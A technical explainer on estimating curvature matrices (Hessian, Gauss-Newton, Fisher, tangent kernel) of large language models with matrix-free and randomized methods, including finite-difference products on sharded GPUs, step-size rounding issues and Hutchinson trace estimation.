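# Estimating the curvature and gradient kernels of large language models with randomized linear algebra

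## The matrices and why they cannot be stored

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss, a number that is large when the network predicts badly. The gradient is the slope of the loss at the current parameters, and curvature is the rate at which that slope changes as the parameters move. The loss rises steeply in a few directions and hardly changes in most. A square matrix with one row and one column per parameter holds the curvature in every direction. For a large language model, this matrix has billions of rows and columns, which makes it too large to store. Researchers therefore estimate its properties with randomized linear algebra, which uses the matrix's products with random vectors.

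Several different matrices go by the name of curvature in this literature, and papers confuse them often enough that the definitions matter.

### The loss and its Hessian

Write $\theta$ for the vector of all $D$ parameters. Given a stretch of text $x_n$, a language model returns a vector of outputs $f_n$, one score for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The label $y_n$ is the token that really came next. A loss function $\ell$ compares the two. For language models it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. The training loss is the average over $N$ examples:

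$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\ell(f_n,y_n).$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ lists the $D$ first derivatives of the loss $L$. The Jacobian $J_n$ holds the first derivatives of the outputs, with a row for each output and a column for each parameter. By the chain rule, the gradient for one example is $g_n=J_n^\top\nabla_f\ell_n$, where $\nabla_f\ell_n$ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to the outputs.

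The Hessian $H=\nabla^2L$ is the matrix of second derivatives, with entries $H_{ij}=\partial^2L/\partial\theta_i\partial\theta_j$. A small step $\delta$ in the parameters changes the gradient by about $H\delta$ and the loss by about $\nabla L^\top\delta+\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$.

For most steps, the change in the gradient points in a different direction from the step. The exceptions are steps along eigenvectors, the directions $u$ that the Hessian only stretches, shrinks or flips, so that $Hu=\lambda u$. The number $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. The loss curves sharply upwards along an eigenvector with a large positive eigenvalue, barely curves if the eigenvalue is near zero, and curves downwards if it is negative, as it does across the top of a ridge. The Hessian is symmetric, so it has $D$ perpendicular eigenvectors with real eigenvalues. The full list of eigenvalues is its spectrum.

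The relevant curvature matrix depends on the optimizer. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradients have been, so the relevant matrix for a run under Adam is the preconditioned Hessian $P^{-1}H$. Here $P$ is diagonal with entries $\sqrt{\nu}+\epsilon$, where $\nu$ is the running average of squared gradients and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. This product is not symmetric, but its eigenvalues are real because it shares them with the symmetric matrix $P^{-1/2}HP^{-1/2}$, as Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*.

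### Splitting the Hessian in two

The gradient for one example is a sum over outputs $c$ of two factors, the slope of the loss in that output and the slope of that output in the parameters. Differentiating again with the product rule gives one term for each factor:

$$H=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_nJ_n^\top(\nabla_f^2\ell_n)\,J_n}_{G}\;+\;\frac1N\sum_n\sum_c\frac{\partial\ell_n}{\partial f_{n,c}}\,\nabla_\theta^2f_{n,c}.$$

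The matrix $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which measures the curvature that comes from the loss function alone. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) derives it by replacing the model with its linear approximation at the current parameters and taking the Hessian of the resulting loss. Cross-entropy and squared error are convex in the outputs, so $\nabla_f^2\ell_n$ has no negative eigenvalues. The matrix $G$ has none either, because $v^\top Gv$ is an average of the nonnegative terms $(J_nv)^\top(\nabla_f^2\ell_n)(J_nv)$.

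The other term holds the model's own second derivatives, each weighted by a residual, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds the gap between $H$ and $G$ by the total size of the residuals and the largest second derivative of any output. The gap is zero when the model fits every example perfectly. A language model never does so on ordinary text, because many different tokens could follow most passages. But the residuals still cancel on average if the model's probabilities match the true next-token frequencies.

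How much the leftover term matters in practice depends on which eigenvalues one examines and whether the optimizer's rescaling is applied. *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner* (2024) cites earlier work in which $G$ closely tracked the full Hessian during training. On a language model of 150 million parameters, Meterez and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalues of $G$ and $H$ agreed. After Adam's rescaling, however, the Hessian's negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as its positive ones at a batch size of 64, and much larger at 1,024. The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ cannot capture these negative eigenvalues by construction.

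### The Fisher matrix and the gradient covariance

The Fisher matrix starts from probabilities instead of the loss. For each input it takes labels $\tilde y$ drawn from the model's own predictions and averages the outer products of the resulting gradients:

$$F=\frac1N\sum_n\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim p_\theta(\cdot|x_n)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tilde y|x_n)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tilde y|x_n)^\top\big].$$

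The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how fast the model's predicted distribution changes as the parameters change. For a small parameter step $\delta$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is about $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$.

For softmax with cross-entropy, $F$ and $G$ are the same matrix, provided the softmax is counted as part of the loss and not the model. Let $p$ be the vector of predicted probabilities and $e_y$ the vector with a one at token $y$ and zeros elsewhere. The gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs is $p-e_y$, and the second derivative is $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$, which does not depend on the label. Averaging $(p-e_{\tilde y})(p-e_{\tilde y})^\top$ over labels $\tilde y$ drawn from $p$ also gives $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$, so both definitions put the same matrix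 between $J_n^\top$ and $J_n$. $F$ and $G$ are also equal for squared error if the output is treated as the mean of a normal distribution with variance one. Martens extends the result to every exponential-family distribution whose natural parameters are the model's outputs.

The gradient covariance looks almost identical but uses the true labels:

$$E=\frac1N\sum_ng_ng_n^\top.$$

It measures how the gradients of individual examples spread out around zero, since the mean gradient is not subtracted. Machine-learning papers often call it the empirical Fisher, and some simply call it the Fisher. Despite the name "empirical Fisher", it is not a sample-based estimate of $F$, because the true labels do not come from the model's distribution. Statisticians use "empirical Fisher" for $F$ itself when the inputs come from a data set.

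With squared error, for example, $E$ averages $r_n^2J_n^\top J_n$, where $r_n$ is the residual, while $F$ averages $J_n^\top J_n$. As the fit improves, $E$ shrinks to zero and $F$ approaches the Hessian. Kunstner and colleagues concede that $E$ meets the formal definition of a Gauss-Newton matrix, but only if the model and loss are separated in an odd way, with the probability of the correct label as the model's output and only the logarithm as the loss. The slope of that logarithm can never reach zero, so a good fit no longer guarantees a good approximation. The two matrices do converge if the model can represent the true distribution and has seen enough data to find it, which Kunstner and colleagues consider unlikely for large networks. They also reject saving computation as a reason to use $E$, since sampling one label from the model per example gives an unbiased estimate of $F$ with the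 same amount of computation.

### The tangent kernel

The last matrix has rows for examples instead of parameters. The tangent kernel collects the inner products between output gradients:

$$K_{(n,c),(n',c')}=\nabla_\theta f_{n,c}^\top\,\nabla_\theta f_{n',c'}.$$

Each entry of the gradient kernel $K$ measures how far a small parameter step that raises output $c$ on example $n$ would also move output $c'$ on example $n'$. If the entry for two passages is large, the model's outputs on them depend on the same parameters in the same way. Theorists introduced the kernel for idealized, very wide networks, and the version computed for an actual finite network is called the empirical tangent kernel. Stacking all the Jacobians into one tall matrix $J$ gives $K=JJ^\top$.

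### An example by hand

Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. It shifts its input by $a$ and then multiplies by $b$, so $f(x)=b(x+a)$, with $a=0$ and $b=2$. The data are two points, $x=1$ with label $2$ and $x=-1$ with label $-8$. The loss for each is half the squared error. The model predicts $2$ and $-2$, so the residuals (prediction minus label) are $0$ and $6$.

The output gradient with respect to $(a,b)$ is $(b,\,x+a)$, which is $(2,1)$ at the first point and $(2,-1)$ at the second. The average of their outer products is the Gauss-Newton matrix, and their inner products are the entries of the tangent kernel. The only nonzero second derivative of the model is the mixed one, $\partial^2f/\partial a\,\partial b=1$. Weighted by the mean residual of $3$, it adds $3$ to both off-diagonal entries of the Hessian. For the preconditioned Hessian, we assume the optimizer divides steps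 in $a$ by $4$ and leaves steps in $b$ unchanged.

| Matrix | Rows | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian | (4, 3) and (3, 1) | 5.85 and −0.85 |
| Gauss-Newton, equal to Fisher | (4, 0) and (0, 1) | 4 and 1 |
| Gradient covariance | (72, −36) and (−36, 18) | 90 and 0 |
| Tangent kernel | (5, 3) and (3, 5) | 8 and 2 |
| Preconditioned Hessian | (1, 0.75) and (3, 1) | 2.5 and −0.5 |

The loss curves downwards along the Hessian's eigenvector with eigenvalue $-0.85$, which is roughly $(0.53,-0.85)$. The Gauss-Newton matrix gives an upward curvature of $1.83$ in the same direction. The gradient covariance has a zero eigenvalue because the model already fits the first point, so that point contributes no gradient. Changing the second label to $-2$ makes the model fit both points. The Hessian then equals the Gauss-Newton matrix, with eigenvalues $4$ and $1$, and every entry of the gradient covariance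 is zero.

*Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison on the Rosenbrock function, a standard two-variable test problem for optimizers, where the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix differ in only one entry.

### What researchers conclude from these matrices

Four kinds of claims about language models rely on such estimates. The first is about memorization. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) sorted the directions in a model's weight matrices by curvature averaged over many texts. They argue that the high-curvature directions serve many inputs, while the low-curvature ones hold passages that the model recites word for word. (Each memorized passage has high curvature in its own direction, but averaging over many texts makes that curvature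 low.) The second is about circuits, the parts of a network that carry out identifiable computations. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) trained small networks to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock, and found that the leading eigenvectors of the tangent kernel align with the sine and cosine waves those networks use for the addition. The third is about data attribution, which means identifying the training examples that caused a behaviour. Its main tool, the influence function, multiplies the gradient of the behaviour by the inverse Hessian and then by the gradient of the training example. The fourth is about training stability. On a quadratic loss, plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ diverges once the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds $2/\eta$, and Meterez and colleagues conclude from their experiments that most language-model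 training happens near a similar limit.

These uses differ in which eigenvalues must be estimated accurately. Stability depends on the few largest. The influence function divides by the eigenvalues, so errors in the small ones can dominate the result, though they are harmless in other uses.

### The size problem and the way out

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has $(7\times10^9)^2$, or about $4.9\times10^{19}$, entries. At four bytes each, they would fill nearly 200 million terabytes, while the model itself takes up 28 gigabytes. Because the Hessian is symmetric, only about half the entries need to be stored, but these would still fill nearly 100 million terabytes. Computing the eigenvalues would be even harder because the work grows with the cube of the number of parameters. A machine doing $10^{18}$ operations a second would need on the order of ten thousand years.

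The Jacobian, from which these matrices can be computed, is also too large to store. Lin gives the example of a model with 100 million parameters, 1,000 examples and 100 outputs, whose Jacobian would take 40,000 gigabytes. Dangel, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that even a few columns of a curvature matrix are too much to store for most purposes, because each column is as long as the parameter vector.

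Software can compute $Hv$ for any vector $v$ without forming $H$, by differentiating the inner product of the gradient with $v$. According to figures that Dangel and colleagues cite, a curvature product of this kind takes two to four times as long as a gradient and two to three times the memory. An algorithm that uses a matrix only through such products is called matrix-free. It needs only a way to multiply the matrix by a vector, so the same algorithm runs unchanged on $H$, $G$, $F$, $E$ or $K$. *HessFormer* (2025) used matrix-free methods to estimate spectra for a model with 70 billion parameters, when the largest open models had more than 700 billion. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) has since reached 100 billion.

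What remains is to choose the vectors. Random ones work because they favour no eigenvector over another. Draw the entries of $v$ independently, with mean zero and variance $1/D$, and write $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ for the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $H$. Then

$$v^\top Hv=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(v^\top u_i)^2,$$

and each squared overlap $(v^\top u_i)^2$ has the same expected value, $1/D$. On average the product therefore equals the mean eigenvalue. The argument holds just as well for any function applied to the eigenvalues, and Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, use it to estimate what share of the spectrum lies near any given value.

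If the random vector's entries are plus or minus one, which have variance one, the expected product is the sum of the eigenvalues instead of their mean. For the hand-worked Hessian, the vector $(1,1)$ gives $11$ and the vector $(1,-1)$ gives $-1$. Their average is $5$, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues, $5.85-0.85$, but either vector alone would have given a poor estimate. The scatter is much smaller with millions of parameters, and Ghorbani and colleagues prove that the error in their smoothed spectrum shrinks as the parameter count grows. But when there are seven billion eigenvalues, each gets on average one seven-billionth of the weight, so a single random product reveals almost nothing about the largest. Finding the largest requires multiplying by the same matrix repeatedly, so what can be measured depends on how much computation each multiplication takes.

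## Multiplying by the curvature of a model spread over many chips

Multiplying a vector by a curvature matrix takes as much computation as one and a half to five gradients, depending on the matrix, the method and the software. Two exact methods, one for the Hessian and one for the Gauss-Newton matrix, differentiate the model's own computation. A third method takes less computation but is approximate: it subtracts two gradients taken at slightly different parameters. This is the method that has been used at 100 billion parameters, and its accuracy depends on a step size that is easy to get wrong.

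### Exact Hessian products

The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along $v$:

$$Hv=\frac{\partial}{\partial r}\nabla L(\theta+rv)\Big|_{r=0}.$$

*Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* (Pearlmutter, 1993) turns this identity into an algorithm. A program that computes a gradient is a sequence of simple operations, and the algorithm differentiates each one with respect to $r$. The extended program computes both the value of each quantity and its rate of change along $v$. If a layer multiplies its input $y$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give $x=Wy$, and $V$ is the part of $v$ that belongs to $W$, then the product rule gives $\dot x=W\dot y+Vy$, where dots mark rates of change. Differentiating the backward pass in the same way gives $Hv$ alongside the gradient.

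The two-parameter model from the previous section, $f(x)=b(x+a)$ with $a=0$ and $b=2$, shows the steps. The direction $v=(1,0)$ moves only $a$, so both predictions, and therefore both residuals, change at rate $2$. The gradient for one example is its residual times $(b,\,x+a)$, so by the product rule it changes at rate $2(b,\,x+a)$ plus the residual times $(0,1)$. This is $(4,2)$ for the first example, whose residual is $0$, and $(4,-2)+(0,6)=(4,4)$ for the second, whose residual is $6$. The average is $(4,3)$, the first row of the Hessian.

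Most software can also differentiate the inner product of the gradient with $v$, as mentioned in the previous section. This double backward pass needs more memory in principle, because the second pass uses the intermediate values of the gradient computation as well as those of the model.

According to Pearlmutter, the extra work is about the same as computing one gradient. In a benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, a whole product took two to three times as long as a gradient in the JAX library, for an image network and two transformers (the architecture behind language models). In PyTorch, which most researchers use, it took four to five times as long for the transformers. The gap may have narrowed, since the benchmark used software from around the end of 2023 and ran PyTorch without compilation.

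### The Gauss-Newton product

The Gauss-Newton matrix is an average of terms $J_n^\top(\nabla_f^2\ell_n)J_n$, and multiplying by it means applying the three factors from right to left. A forward pass that carries rates of change gives $u=J_nv$, the speed at which each output moves. The loss curvature comes next. For softmax cross-entropy it is $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$, and

$$(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top)\,u=p\odot(u-p^\top u),$$

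where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The program subtracts the average change under the model's own probabilities and weights what remains by those probabilities, so it never forms a matrix with a row for every token in the vocabulary. An ordinary backward pass, started from this vector instead of the loss gradient, then applies $J_n^\top$.

In the example, both outputs move at rate $2$ and the loss curvature is $1$. The backward pass gives $(4,2)$ and $(4,-2)$, whose average $(4,0)$ is the first row of the Gauss-Newton matrix. This calculation does not use the residual. The product takes about one and a half times as many operations as a gradient, because the forward derivative adds roughly one forward pass to the usual forward and backward passes.

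Memory can still be a problem. The Python library hessian_eigenthings, which computes curvature products, includes a fully automatic version of these steps, but its *Operators* documentation page warns that large vocabularies can make memory use grow sharply. The library's default therefore replaces the forward derivative with the difference between the outputs at two shifted parameter settings, which keeps peak memory at that of one normal training step.

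### The difference of two gradients

The same trick works for the Hessian. Shift the parameters a small step $\varepsilon$ along $v$ and call the gradient there $g_+$. Shift them the same distance the other way from the starting point and call the gradient there $g_-$. Then

$$Hv\approx\frac{g_+-g_-}{2\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $v=(1,0)$, the two gradients in the example are $(6.4,-2.68)$ and $(5.6,-3.28)$. Their difference divided by $0.2$ is $(4,3)$, the exact answer. Reusing the unshifted gradient $(6,-3)$ would save a gradient computation but give $(4,3.2)$, because the error proportional to $\varepsilon$ cancels only when the shifts are symmetric.

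This requires two gradients, which any code that can train the model can compute. It gives the Hessian product averaged over the line segment between the two shifted points. Granziol and Juarev prove a similar result for second differences of the loss itself, and suggest that such averaging usefully smooths away fine ripples in the loss. Their toy experiment gives little support for this. On a bowl-shaped loss with ripples, an accelerated optimizer converged when they set its steps from the curvature at a point, but not when they used the averaged curvature.

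### Why exact products are awkward at scale

A transformer combines information from different tokens through attention, which for a text of $N$ tokens involves an $N\times N$ matrix of weights. FlashAttention and similar kernels (programs written for the GPU) never store the full matrix. They compute it in small tiles held in the GPU's fast on-chip memory, and recompute the tiles during the backward pass. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) points out that these kernels typically don't provide second derivatives. A double backward pass therefore has to use slower attention code that stores the full matrices, so *HessFormer*, for instance, switches the fast kernel off.

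The fallback runs out of memory quickly. In *FlashBoB*, Givans, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) tested a single attention layer of the size used in GPT-2 Small, a model with about 124 million parameters. With a batch of four sequences, the ordinary PyTorch code exhausted an 80-gigabyte GPU at 8,192 tokens. At that length, one set of attention matrices for all the sequences and heads has 3.2 billion entries, and the second derivative needs several such sets.

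Their own kernel removes this obstacle with two passes over the data, one along the rows of the attention matrix and then one along the columns. The second derivative of the softmax depends on two sums for each row, and one of them seems to require the other first, which suggests four passes. Two are enough because both sums enter the later formulas only as simple corrections, so the kernel can accumulate everything else during the row pass and apply the corrections at the end of each row. It handled 262,144 tokens on the same GPU. In complete second-order training steps on ten models, it ran 1.6 to 3.8 times as fast as the best exact alternative that fitted in memory.

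Gauss-Newton products need the forward derivative of attention, which fast attention kernels have lacked. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) describes a kernel that rebuilds the attention probabilities tile by tile and adds up the effects of changing values and changing scores, with a correction that keeps the probabilities summing to one. So by late 2026, researchers can compute exact products with fast attention, but they have to install special kernels.

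Sharding is the other difficulty. A model too large for one GPU is usually trained with fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), in which each GPU stores only a shard of the parameters. The GPUs gather a layer's shards just before using it and discard them afterwards. After the backward pass, they sum their gradients, and each keeps the part for its own shard. PyTorch's FSDP doesn't record this summing for automatic differentiation, so a second backward pass can't differentiate through it.

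*HessFormer* avoided this problem by placing whole layers on different GPUs. This preserves the record, but the layers run one after another, so only one GPU works at a time. In its compute accounts, the paper allows three hours on an eight-GPU server for each product.

### Shifting each shard in place

A difference of gradients needs no second backward pass, and it suits sharding well because adding $\varepsilon v$ to the parameters requires no communication. In Granziol and Juarev's algorithm, each GPU holds the part of $v$ that matches its own shard. One product then goes as follows:

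1. Each GPU adds $\varepsilon v$ to its shard, and the GPUs compute an ordinary gradient over all the batches.
2. Each GPU subtracts $2\varepsilon v$, and the GPUs go through the same batches again, this time subtracting the new gradients from the stored ones.
3. Each GPU adds $\varepsilon v$ to restore its parameters, and divides its share of the result by $2\varepsilon$.

The product is already sharded across the GPUs. Computing it requires as much communication as computing two gradients, plus at most one number that the GPUs combine to normalize vectors. The Lanczos algorithm, which estimates a spectrum from repeated products, added only 1.3% and 1.8% to the running time in two tests.

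Granziol and Juarev timed the method on models from the Qwen family. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, multiplying a vector by the curvature took 12.40 seconds on one GPU and 2.16 seconds on eight, a speedup of 5.7. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it took 9.36 seconds on one eight-GPU server and 5.20 seconds on two, even though the batch grew from 64 to 72 sequences.

They also compared the method with *HessFormer* on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, using eight GPUs for each. Their method took 22.21 seconds and *HessFormer* took 89.57, which they describe as a fourfold speedup. However, their method used a batch of 80 sequences and *HessFormer* used 32. If each figure is the time for one batch, their method is ten times faster per sequence. They don't give the sequence length for this comparison, and the 22.21 seconds is hard to reconcile with the 9.36 seconds for a batch of 64 in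 the scaling test. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of subtracting gradients, because *HessFormer* was also running with seven idle GPUs and without fast attention.

Readily available software does less than this. By default, hessian_eigenthings uses the exact double backward pass, which its documentation recommends for models of up to about 7 billion parameters on a single device. According to its *Distributed (DDP)* page, the library can average products across GPUs that each hold the whole model, but support for sharded models is still planned. Another library, curvlinops, computes Hessian products on small batches, for the whole matrix or for chosen blocks of parameters.

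### Choosing the step

Expanding the two shifted gradients in powers of $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\nabla L(\theta\pm\varepsilon v)=\nabla L\pm\varepsilon Hv+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\nabla(D_v^2L)\pm\frac{\varepsilon^3}{6}\nabla(D_v^3L)+\dots,$$

where $D_v^kL$ is the $k$-th derivative of the loss along $v$. Subtracting the two and dividing by $2\varepsilon$ leaves $Hv$ plus a truncation error of $\frac{\varepsilon^2}{6}\nabla(D_v^3L)$. A smaller step reduces it.

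Rounding pushes the other way. A computer stores each number to a limited relative precision $\varepsilon_{\text{mach}}$, so each gradient carries an error of about $\varepsilon_{\text{mach}}\|\nabla L\|$. The two gradients are nearly equal, and subtracting them removes most of what they share but none of the error, which the division by $\varepsilon$ then magnifies. The total error is therefore about

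$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{6}\,\|\nabla(D_v^3L)\|+\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{mach}}}{\varepsilon}\,\|\nabla L\|.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\varepsilon$ to zero gives the best step,

$$\varepsilon^\star=\left(\frac{3\,\varepsilon_{\text{mach}}\|\nabla L\|}{\|\nabla(D_v^3L)\|}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Granziol and Juarev derive the same formula without the factor of 3. At this step, the error scales with $\varepsilon_{\text{mach}}^{2/3}$.

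Evaluating the formula requires guessing the ratio of the two norms. If the norms are similar, $\varepsilon^\star$ is roughly the cube root of the precision. For 32-bit arithmetic, with a precision of about $1.2\times10^{-7}$, Granziol and Juarev give a best step of $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ and an error of about $10^{-5}$. For bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, they give a step of about $10^{-1}$ and an error of about $10^{-2}$. The default steps listed in hessian_eigenthings' *Numerical stability* are $10^{-3}$ for 32-bit arithmetic and $0.1$ for bfloat16.

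Their experiments point to smaller steps. They estimated spectra for Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters, at a range of steps. Isolated large eigenvalues stood out from the rest between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$. At $10^{-5}$ and at $10^{-2}$ the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. The working range thus meets the predicted 32-bit range only at its edge, and lies a hundred to a thousand times below the bfloat16 value. (The bfloat16 spectra in this experiment used that format for storing the vectors $v$, which is a separate choice from the format of the weights.)

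The most likely explanation is that the two norms differ greatly. For the best 32-bit step size to be $10^{-3}$, the norm of $\nabla(D_v^3L)$ would have to be a few hundred times that of the gradient, and for $10^{-4}$, a few hundred thousand times. Neither ratio is implausible for a trained model, whose gradient is small and whose loss curves sharply in a few directions. Because the best step size depends on this ratio as well as on the precision of the arithmetic, anyone using the method has to try several step sizes and see where the spectrum stops changing.

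### A shift too small to register

The error formula assumes that the parameters move by exactly $\varepsilon v$. Pearlmutter had already warned that they may not, because adding a tiny number to a large one loses digits of the tiny one. The risk grows with the size of the model, because Granziol and Juarev's formula assumes a vector of length one, and spreading that length over more parameters makes each one move less.

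The following check is an original calculation and does not come from their paper. For OpenAI's open-weight model, with about $1.2\times10^{11}$ parameters, they used a step of $10^{-4}$. If the vector is spread evenly, each weight should move by

$$\frac{10^{-4}}{\sqrt{1.2\times10^{11}}}\approx2.9\times10^{-10}.$$

A typical weight in a large language model has a magnitude of around $0.02$, where neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are $1.9\times10^{-9}$ apart. The computer rounds each sum to the nearest number it can store, so adding a shift smaller than half that spacing, $9.3\times10^{-10}$, leaves the weight unchanged. The table repeats the calculation for the Pythia models. A value below one in the last column means that the weight does not change.

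| Model | Step | Shift per weight | Shift divided by half the spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | $10^{-3}$ | $7.9\times10^{-8}$ | 85 |
| Pythia-160M | $10^{-4}$ | $7.9\times10^{-9}$ | 8.5 |
| Pythia-160M | $10^{-5}$ | $7.9\times10^{-10}$ | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B | $10^{-4}$ | $2.7\times10^{-9}$ | 2.9 |
| 120-billion model | $10^{-4}$ | $2.9\times10^{-10}$ | 0.31 |

For Pythia-160M, the shifts register at both steps where the spectrum showed structure, but most are lost at $10^{-5}$, where the structure disappeared. Lost shifts may therefore explain the disappearance just as well as gradient errors do. For the 120-billion-parameter model, the step of $10^{-4}$ is too small to register on a typical weight.

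Only some of the shifts are lost, because small weights have finer spacing and do move, and the entries of a random vector vary in size. If the weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $0.02$, a shift of typical size vanishes for about seven in ten of them. For more than two in five weights, the doubled shift in the other direction vanishes as well. The computed product is then for a different vector, whose entries for those weights are zero. The error is smaller for vectors concentrated on fewer weights, which the Lanczos algorithm may produce after the first product. In bfloat16 the problem would be far worse, because the spacing near $0.02$ is $1.2\times10^{-4}$ and almost no weights would move.

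Rescaling the vector or the step to suit the parameter count would avoid the problem. Granziol and Juarev's paper doesn't mention such rescaling in its text or appendix, and it gives no link to its code, so we don't know whether the program does it. hessian_eigenthings does not. Its step for the Hessian depends only on the number format. Its Gauss-Newton version divides $v$ by its length, which protects against very short vectors but still shifts each weight less in a larger model.

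A step of about $3\times10^{-3}$ might solve this. It would shift each weight of the 120-billion-parameter model by the same amount as a step of $10^{-4}$ does in Pythia-160M, and it lies within the range that the error formula suggests for 32-bit arithmetic. But a step that suits an evenly spread vector may be too long for one that points along a sharply curved direction, where the truncation error is larger. Computing exact products avoids this problem because it never adds $v$ to the weights.

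Rounding can also prevent the final addition from restoring the weights exactly. With the shifts above, the first addition leaves a weight near $0.01$ unchanged, the doubled subtraction moves it by one floating-point spacing, and the final addition leaves it there, one spacing away from its starting value. The change is about one part in ten million and hardly matters for a single product. The finite-difference code in hessian_eigenthings avoids it by keeping a copy of the weights, which requires memory for a second set.

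### Which data, and the same data twice

The Hessian is an average over all the training examples, but multiplying a vector by it over trillions of tokens would take as long as training the model, so researchers use a random sample. For any fixed direction, the curvature measured on the sample is right on average, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size. But the sample's largest eigenvalue is too large on average, because it is the highest curvature over all directions, and the maximum tends to fall in a direction where the sampling error is positive. The most negative eigenvalue is too negative on average for the same reason.

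Experiments have given conflicting results on how much this matters. *HessFormer* found large negative eigenvalues for Pythia-12B on a small sample of the Pile, the model's training data, but they disappeared with a larger sample. On text from another source, they shrank but remained. Granziol and Juarev enlarged their sample thirtyfold for Pythia-160M and saw no meaningful change. They conclude that small samples are enough, but one model with 160 million parameters is weak evidence for that when the 12-billion-parameter model behaved differently. The *HessFormer* result is also uncertain, because the paper did not repeat the runs with other random samples.

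Both gradients in a difference must use the same batch, however it is chosen. Otherwise the difference includes the gap between the two batches' gradients, which is unrelated to curvature, and dividing by $2\varepsilon$ multiplies that gap by 5,000 when $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$. In the two-parameter example, using the second data point for one gradient and the first for the other gives about $(60{,}000,\,-30{,}000)$ instead of $(4,3)$.

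Dropout causes the same problem. It switches off a random selection of a network's units on each pass during training, so two passes with different selections compute different functions. *HessFormer* puts the model into evaluation mode, which turns dropout off. Granziol and Juarev kept a model in training mode in one of their experiments so that the products would match the true training objective. Training mode is safe only if the model has no dropout, which is true of many recent language models, or if both passes use the same random selection.

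The batches also have to stay fixed from one product to the next, even when each product is exact. Otherwise the same $v$ gives a different $Hv$ each time, and an algorithm that multiplies repeatedly is no longer working with a single matrix.

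## From matrix-vector products to a spectrum: trace estimates and Lanczos quadrature

With the batches fixed, every product involves the same matrix $A$, which can be the Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix or any other symmetric matrix from the first section. We can estimate its trace, which is the sum of its diagonal entries and also of its eigenvalues, from a few separate products. To estimate the rough shape of the whole spectrum, we use a chain of products, each starting from the result of the last.

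### Hutchinson's trace estimator

Draw a probe $v$ whose $D$ entries are independent coin flips, plus or minus one, and compute $v^\top Av$. This takes one curvature product and one inner product. Hutchinson's estimator repeats it for $s$ probes and averages:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{tr}}(A)=\frac1s\sum_{k=1}^{s}v_k^\top Av_k.$$

To see why the estimate is right on average, write out one term:

$$v^\top Av=\sum_iA_{ii}v_i^2+\sum_{i\neq j}A_{ij}v_iv_j.$$

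Every $v_i^2$ equals one, so the first sum is exactly the trace. Each product $v_iv_j$ in the second sum is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so that sum has mean zero. All the error comes from the off-diagonal entries, and its variance is $\frac2s\sum_{i\neq j}A_{ij}^2$.

Other probes with mean-zero, variance-one entries also give the right average, but the variance of the estimate differs. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa, 2026) advises against normally distributed entries because they give a larger variance, $\frac2s\sum_i\lambda_i^2$. For probes drawn uniformly from a sphere, each $\lambda_i$ in that formula is replaced by its distance from the mean eigenvalue (apart from a factor close to one), so these probes do well when the eigenvalues cluster far from zero.

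For the hand-worked Hessian, with rows $(4,3)$ and $(3,1)$, the trace estimate from one sign probe has a variance of $2(9+9)=36$. This matches the two results from the first section, $11$ and $-1$, which each lie $6$ away from the trace of $5$. Probes with normal entries would give a variance of $70$, and probes drawn from the sphere would give $22.5$. Reducing the typical error to $0.5$ would take 144 sign probes, whereas two matrix-vector products are enough to recover the whole matrix.

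The relative error tends to be smaller for large matrices. If $A$ has no negative eigenvalues, the relative variance is at most $\frac2s\sum\lambda_i^2/(\sum\lambda_i)^2$, and the square root of this bound limits the typical relative error. For one probe, that limit is 0.002% if 7 billion eigenvalues are equal and 141% if a single eigenvalue makes up the whole trace. Language models fall between these extremes. Meterez and colleagues found that in the tail of the Gauss-Newton spectrum, the $i$-th eigenvalue falls roughly as $1/i^{0.96}$. If all 7 billion eigenvalues fell as $1/i$, the limit for one probe would be 7.8%.

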